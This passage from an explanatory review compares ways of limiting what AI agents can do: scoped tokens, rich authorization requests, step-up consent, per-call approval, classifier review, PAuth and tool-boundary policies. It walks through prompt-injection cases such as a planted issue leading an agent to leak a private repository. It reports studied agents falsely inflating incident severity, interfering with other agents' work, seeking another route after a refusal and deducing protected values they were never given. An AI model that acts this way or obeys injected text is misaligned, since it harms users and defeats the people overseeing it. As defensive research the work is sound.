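Kanchi then added a monitor that refused any action on work not assigned to the agent. In the incident queue, interference had occurred in 3, 27 and 24 of 40 episodes for the three models, and the monitor reduced it to zero for all three. The monitor refuses exactly what the study counts as a violation, so Kanchi treats this result as a check that the monitor works. The paired-replay study has the same circularity, but here Kanchi also measured harm separately, by whether the other agent missed a deadline it could have met. The monitor reduced these misses to zero, from 15 of 40 episodes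 for Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 for DeepSeek.

Even so, agents could still move their own incident up the queue by exaggerating its severity. They were allowed to make this change to their own incident, but the value they entered was false, like the bank details in Ben's summary. This happened in three of the 120 episodes with the monitor. It also happened twice when Kanchi replaced the monitor with a model that judged each call, and in one of those cases it made the other agent miss its deadline.

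Kanchi argues that organizations can't reissue permissions for every task, so in practice an agent's permissions stay broader than its assignment. Hagverdiyev's scoped token depends on someone having already matched its permissions to the assignment.

### What nobody has measured

None of these studies has shown a scoped service refusing a request that injected text caused a frontier model to make. Hagverdiyev tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and neither made a compromised request in a combined 487 usable decisions under attack. This is mildly encouraging about the models, but it means these runs did not test the scopes. Hagverdiyev also used only the same simple attacks. Kanchi did not expose the newer models to injection, and Mellafe Zuvic's survey of 27 models, which included flagships, counted attempts against simulated tools.

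These studies also did not test tokens from real services. Hagverdiyev compares unlimited access with a list that fits one task exactly, while a GitHub token for one repository or a Gmail grant for a whole mailbox lies somewhere between. How well such a token limits harm depends on how much it covers beyond the task.

No one knows what share of real attacks stays within scope. The nearest count comes from *ROPE (2026)*, which examines the 51 benchmark attacks that got past a defence that checks where the values in tool calls came from. In 23, the harm was in the agent's message to its user, with no tool call involved. In 21, it was in the content sent to a destination the user had chosen, as in Ben's case. In the other 7, the user had let outside material decide a sensitive value. The proportions may be very different among attacks on real users, because researchers wrote these attacks for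 a benchmark and the count includes only those that got past one defence.

Public cases can't show how much harm scopes contain, because researchers publish attacks that work. The attacks on GitHub, Atlassian, Supabase and Gmail users all stayed within what the token allowed. An injected request that a service refuses usually leaves only an error in a log. The service could count those refusals, but it would not know which came from attacks and which from agents' mistakes. It can't count within-scope misuse the same way, because those requests look like all the others it accepts.

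## Authorizing a single operation instead of a kind of action

The false bank details in Ben's summary got past a permission list because the list specified the action and recipient but left the contents to the agent. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces such problems to a mismatch between what a scope describes and what a user asks for. A scope names an operator, which is a kind of call, such as "transfer", while the user wants an operation, which is one call with its values, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". Under OAuth, the bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, and the user has to agree or give up the task. The token doesn't specify the amount or recipient, or limit the agent to one transfer.

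Some real scopes fix a value as well as a kind of action. A fine-grained GitHub token can limit access to one repository, but it doesn't restrict the text of a pull request.

### Why adding scopes does not close the gap

A service could offer more and narrower scopes. Sharma and colleagues give three reasons why this fails:

- **Values combine.** A transfer has a recipient, an amount and a date. If a bank offered a separate scope for each combination of 20 recipients, 10 bands of amounts and 12 months, it would need 20 × 10 × 12 = 2,400 scopes (the numbers are only an illustration).
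- **Amounts lie on a continuous range.** A scope for transfers of up to $500 lets a hijacked agent send $499 when the user asked for $100. Narrower bands reduce the excess but never remove it.
- **Some values don't exist yet when the user consents.** If the user says "pay a quarter of my Citi balance from Chase", the amount depends on a number that another bank will supply during the task.

Combinations are the easiest problem to avoid, since an application could fill in the values it needs instead of choosing from a list. Even a loose $500 ceiling is worth having, for the same reason that employers cap refunds. Computed values are harder to handle because no one can write them into a permission in advance.

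### Putting the values in the token request

An OAuth extension already lets an application specify the values of the operation it wants authorized. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, May 2023) gives the example of a request to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A. The application sends a structured record with the amount, the currency, and the payee's name and account number. The authorization server shows the user these details and asks for consent, then enforces that consent together with the resource server.

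The format can also attach different permissions to different resources, such as read access to one directory and write access to one file, which GitHub's token form can't do. A prompt-injected agent could still leak data using only the permitted read and write.

For payments, the extension comes much closer to authorizing a single operation, but the application has to know every value when it requests consent. To pay a quarter of the Citi balance, the agent would first read the balance and then request consent for a specific sum. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a task with many calls becomes a series of confirmations. The agent also writes each request, so a hijacked agent can ask for a transfer to the attacker's account, and only a user who reads the consent screen will stop it.

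Services and applications also have to agree separately on the format of the details because, as Zehavi (2026) notes, the standard does not define how a service describes the formats it accepts. Zehavi's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* proposes a description that applications can look up and an error message for requests with insufficient details. It was still a draft in June 2026.

### Step-up consent

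Another remedy is to start with few permissions and ask for more when the task needs them. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol describes this as step-up authorization:

1. The agent's software, the client, sends a request that its token doesn't cover.
2. The MCP server refuses and names the scopes that the request needs.
3. The client adds those scopes to the ones it has already requested and sends the user back to the authorization server.
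4. If the user agrees, the client gets a new token and repeats the request.

The scopes accumulate. If Sₙ is the set of scopes that the client has requested so far and Rₙ is the set named in the latest refusal, then:

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ Rₙ

The reason, according to the specification, is that a server may name only the scopes for the current request, so a client that asked for only those would lose the permissions it needs for everything else.

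Suppose a code host's scopes name single repositories, and an agent starts with access only to pacman. A planted issue leads the agent to request a private file. The host refuses, and the user sees a consent screen for access to a private repository in the middle of a task about pacman. This is a good time to ask, because the user can see the mismatch. If the user agrees anyway, the agent can complete the theft, and it keeps the new access for later tasks. After enough varied tasks, the token could hold both the private read access and the public write access that the May leak required.

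Step-up consent also starts only when the token lacks a required scope, so it never interrupts misuse of the scopes the token already has. A server could make scopes much finer, since the specification lets it determine the required scopes from the values in a particular request. A bank could in principle require a separate scope for each payment, but the user would then see a consent screen for each one.

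Client support has been uneven. In February 2026, a Cursor user filed a bug report, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, saying that the editor offered no way to grant an additional scope during a session, so the user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. Cursor may have fixed this since.

### Approving every call by hand

An agent can have the user authorize each operation by showing them the call, with all its values, before making it. In the Citi example, a careful user would see a payment of $301 where $300 was due, or a stranger's account in place of Citi's. But the user would have to check numbers they never specified, such as the balance that Citi returned and the amount the agent calculated from it.

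There is little evidence that people check this carefully. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A more informative controlled study used 1,053 testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor for a coding exercise. Each tester saw one prompt whose text had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

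The testers worked in an environment where none of their own code was at risk, so developers might take more care with real projects. Those who reached fifty prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. And Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing the prompts. Even so, a rate this low suggests that a user who approves calls one by one would often miss an attack like the one on pacman, where nothing looked technically dangerous.

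*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents and their users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, with some reports in both groups. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows a short, familiar command but not what the script will do.

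Refusing a call doesn't always stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents by design look for another route after a refusal. It also finds that agents can stay within their permissions while exceeding the task, the problem that scopes don't solve.

Some users who stop approving each action may still be supervising the agent in other ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Interruption can stop a long and visibly wrong course of action, but it is much less useful against a single payment or comment, which takes effect before anyone can react.

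### What coding agents do instead

Coding agents increasingly send these decisions to another model. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, later versions use auto mode by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

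OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. In its common interactive setting, it asks for approval before going beyond those limits, and by default the user decides. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends eligible requests to a separate reviewer agent instead, without changing the sandbox's limits.

Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, or 89%. It checks whether an action matches what the user wanted, which no token check does. It also checks whether a push or pull request will go to a public, private or trusted place, which is close to the check GitHub didn't make in May 2025. However, the classifier has to recognize that the text is confidential, whereas information-flow labels record where the text came from.

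Prompt-injection tests of auto mode are harder to interpret. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times against each model. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But with the safeguards turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. In a separate test with synthetic attacks on coding sessions, Apollo Research helped Anthropic reduce the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7%.

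These improve on a user who clicks without reading, but they depend on a model's judgement, and an attacker can keep trying different wording. The check also runs on the agent's side, so the bank or code host receives a valid token with a permitted request and cannot tell whether any review took place.

### How PAuth checks a payment

Sharma and colleagues move the check to the service and make most of it mechanical with a system called Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization (PAuth). A user who submits a task authorizes only the operations needed to carry it out faithfully. Sharma and colleagues compare this to buying a house through an escrow company, which handles the payments between the parties. The buyer signs one contract, and each party acts when the contract and the facts call for it, without asking the buyer again.

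In their main example, the user writes that if their Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, the agent should pay a quarter of it from their Chase account. The process then runs like this:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't change it, and the agent passes it to both banks.
2. Each bank has its own language model translate the text into a short program that uses the banks' tools. The model gets the task and a description of the tools but no web pages or messages, so a stranger's text in those places cannot reach it.
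3. Ordinary software extracts the parts of the program that determine a call to that bank. Sharma and colleagues call the result a natural-language slice. It describes the expected call as a formula.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi's slice includes this call, so Citi answers $1,200. It sends the number in an envelope, a signed record of a value and the call that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides 1,200 by 4, and compares the result and the recipient with the request. They match, so Chase makes the payment.

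Chase's slice amounts to this:

transfer(from = user's Chase account, to = Citi, amount = balance / 4), if balance > 1000

where "balance" means whatever Citi returned when the agent asked for this user's balance. For a request q and the signed values E that come with it, the check is:

accept(q, slice, E) = tool(q) = tool(slice) and condition(slice, E) and values(q) = values(slice, E)

The `allow` function didn't take the user's task as an input. Here, the agent can't tamper with the task because the user signs it and the bank interprets it. The envelope similarly protects the balance, which the agent carries from one bank to the other. Without Citi's signature, a hijacked agent could report a balance of $40,000 to justify a payment of $10,000.

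The table compares PAuth with two kinds of scope. The last row is an added example.

| Request to Chase | Scope for transfers | Scope for transfers up to $500 | PAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 to Citi, balance $1,200 | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| $301 to Citi, balance $1,200 | Pays | Pays | Asks the user |
| $300 to John, balance $1,200 | Pays | Pays | Asks the user |
| $225 to Citi, balance $900 | Pays | Pays | Asks the user, because the condition fails |

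PAuth's prompt is much more specific than an OAuth consent screen because it names the sum and the recipient. The user sees it only when a request departs from the task.

### The AuthBench results

Sharma and colleagues tested the system with AuthBench, a set they built of 100 user tasks and 634 calls that a faithful agent would not make. Four of its five task groups come from AgentDojo, the test environment that Hagverdiyev also used, and cover banking, Slack, travel and office work. The fifth covers shopping and requires a shop and a bank to cooperate. The bad calls change an amount or recipient, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition.

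PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 bad calls. The results were the same on a second platform, where separate servers exchanged the envelopes over a network. Two qualifications limit these results.

The perfect acceptance rate applies to tasks that the researchers reworded. One original task asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack using details in someone's message. The reworded version gave the colleague's name, email address and channels. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a permission dialog, and the other 29 led to one.

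"Blocked" also means that the server asks the user, because PAuth never refuses a call on its own. A user would have to say no to each of the 634 blocked calls, and the testers in Anthropic's study seldom said no. PAuth asks rarely, and each question signals that something has departed from the task, so people may read its questions more carefully than routine ones. Sharma and colleagues didn't test this with users.

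The result is less circular than the zero in the paired-replay experiment, because the rules came from a language model's translation, which could have been wrong. Two of the researchers read the rules for all 100 tasks and found them correct. GPT-4.1 did the translation in the main runs, and three other models also made no mistakes on parts of the benchmark. Each server pays for its own translation, which costs $0.002 to $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model and the kind of task.

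AuthBench doesn't include repeats of legitimate calls. Sharma and colleagues say PAuth leaves no permission behind after the task, but they don't mention a counter when they describe the check. A second, identical $300 payment might therefore match the same rule. Sharma and colleagues leave repeats from another session to the server's own safeguards.

### What PAuth takes for granted

PAuth assumes that the user's task is unambiguous and that the user reads it carefully before signing. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, since OAuth gives too much permission even for a clear task. That criticism of OAuth is fair, but setting ambiguity aside means that PAuth's guarantee covers only tasks whose wording determines every value.

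If a value is missing, the agent can look it up, rewrite the task with the value highlighted, and ask the user to sign the new version. A hijacked agent could insert the attacker's address, so the user has to check the value before signing. Checking one text at the start may be easier than checking many prompts later. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests, which is weak evidence that people read a whole plan more closely, since they may be rejecting plans that are poor rather than dangerous.

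The server's language model also has to translate the task correctly. If the translation breaks the rules of PAuth's small programming language, the server has the model retry up to twice, and authorizes nothing if it still fails. Sharma and colleagues argue that other errors will nearly always cause an extra question, because a wrong rule would let an attacker's request through only if it happened to match the attacker's account number or amount. This is convincing for account numbers but less so for conditions, where an error can allow a wrong payment without any coincidence. For example, if the model left out the $1,000 threshold, Chase would pay a quarter of any balance.

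*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises a different objection, that deriving permissions from a task is circular if the model being restricted also writes the policy. In PAuth, each server's own model translates the task into permissions, so the objection doesn't apply to that step. It does apply when the agent rewrites the task, and the only safeguard there is the user reading the rewritten version.

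Servers must also be honest about their own data. Citi has to report Citi balances truthfully, but another server can't pass off an invented Citi balance because it lacks Citi's signature. Every connected server also reads the user's task, which it needs to check the agent. If a user asked an agent to move money from one bank to another for better terms, both banks would learn the reason.

PAuth's checks happen only on servers that run it, and the attacker in ShadowLeak would have had no reason to install it on the website that received the stolen data.

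### The pacman issues under PAuth

AuthBench contains no code-hosting tasks, so this part is an analysis of how PAuth's rules would apply to the May attack. Suppose GitHub's MCP server ran PAuth and the user's token covered every repository, as it did in the demonstration.

If the user had asked the agent to look at the open issues in pacman, PAuth would authorize only the calls that list and read those issues. A faithful agent has no reason to open a private repository, write a commit or create a pull request. When the planted issue led the agent to a private file, GitHub would ask the user whether to allow the read, even though the token permitted it. PAuth would also require the user's approval for any change to pacman, which a token limited to pacman would not.

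The request in the demonstration also told the agent to address the issues. No translation of those words can say which files the agent should change or what it should write, because that depends on the issues, and strangers write the issues. The server has two ways to handle this:

- **It can treat the changes as unpredictable.** PAuth already does this for anything that a language model has to produce from a file or message. It gives the value a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the server asks the user about each change. The user is then approving calls one at a time again.
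- **It can treat the issues as part of the task.** The planted issue would then authorize the search through the user's other repositories and the publication of what the agent found. The server would be enforcing the attacker's wishes exactly.

A better language model would not help the server choose, because the user has left the content of the task to whoever writes issues. To separate honest issues from hostile ones, the server needs something other than the user's words, such as who wrote the issue or which data the agent may use.

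The table sorts tasks from the earlier cases in the same way.

| The user's task | What the user's words settle | What other text or the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a quarter of the Citi balance from Chase | The whole payment | Nothing, once Citi supplies the balance |
| Look at pacman's open issues | Which issues to read | Nothing the service needs to allow |
| Address pacman's issues | Which project to work on | Which files to change and what to write |
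| Send Ben a summary of the supplier's email | The recipient | The wording, including any bank details |
| Research the day's mail and check useful sources | Which mail to read | Which websites to open |

In the last three rows, the user deliberately left at least one value in the operation open. People often use agents because they don't want to specify those values. The 29 AuthBench tasks that triggered dialogs in their original wording had a similar problem.

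The user can still specify part of such a task. "Address the issues using only pacman's files" rules out the private read, and a translation could enforce that. It would not determine the content of the pull request, so a stranger might still get harmful code into it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests templates that someone approves in advance for common kinds of task. A template for fixing bugs might allow reads in a single repository and one pull request, which the owner reviews before merging. It would work much like a narrow token with a limit on the number of writes.

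### Rules at the tool boundary

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) places a program between the agent and the service. The program holds the credential, and all calls and answers go through it. Its limits come from written policies rather than from the user's task. The person responsible for the data writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do. The person who builds an agent can add a second policy that narrows the first but can't widen it.

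Besides allowing or refusing a call, the program can narrow a search before sending it, remove records or fields from the answer before they enter the model's context, or hold a call until someone outside the agent decides. A policy that allowed access only to the pacman repository would have stopped the May leak while the user kept a broad token, much like Invariant's rule of one repository per session. The policy would have worked whether the user asked the agent to look at the issues or to address them.

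Millstone and colleagues, of the software company Redpanda Data, tested a simplified version with four models and imitations of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure when protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect. In 3,621 trials, the failure rate in their main comparison fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. Part of this drop probably results from the test's design, because the program removes much of the data that the scorer checks for.

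Agents fulfilled 60.9% of requests, down from 79.1%, partly because some requests needed data that the policy withheld. The share of trials in which an agent did the permitted work without leaking anything rose by about 22 percentage points, as judged by a language model. In four answers, the agent worked out an exact protected value that it had never received, and in another trial it drew a conclusion from the number of records left after filtering.

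This method can also enforce a limit that the user forgot to mention, which PAuth can't. But a policy written in advance is again broader than a single task. Sharma and colleagues intend PAuth to work alongside such limits. For an agent that answers pacman's issues, the most useful rule would be to hold each public write until the owner has read it. Millstone and colleagues designed for that kind of approval, but their experiment didn't test it.
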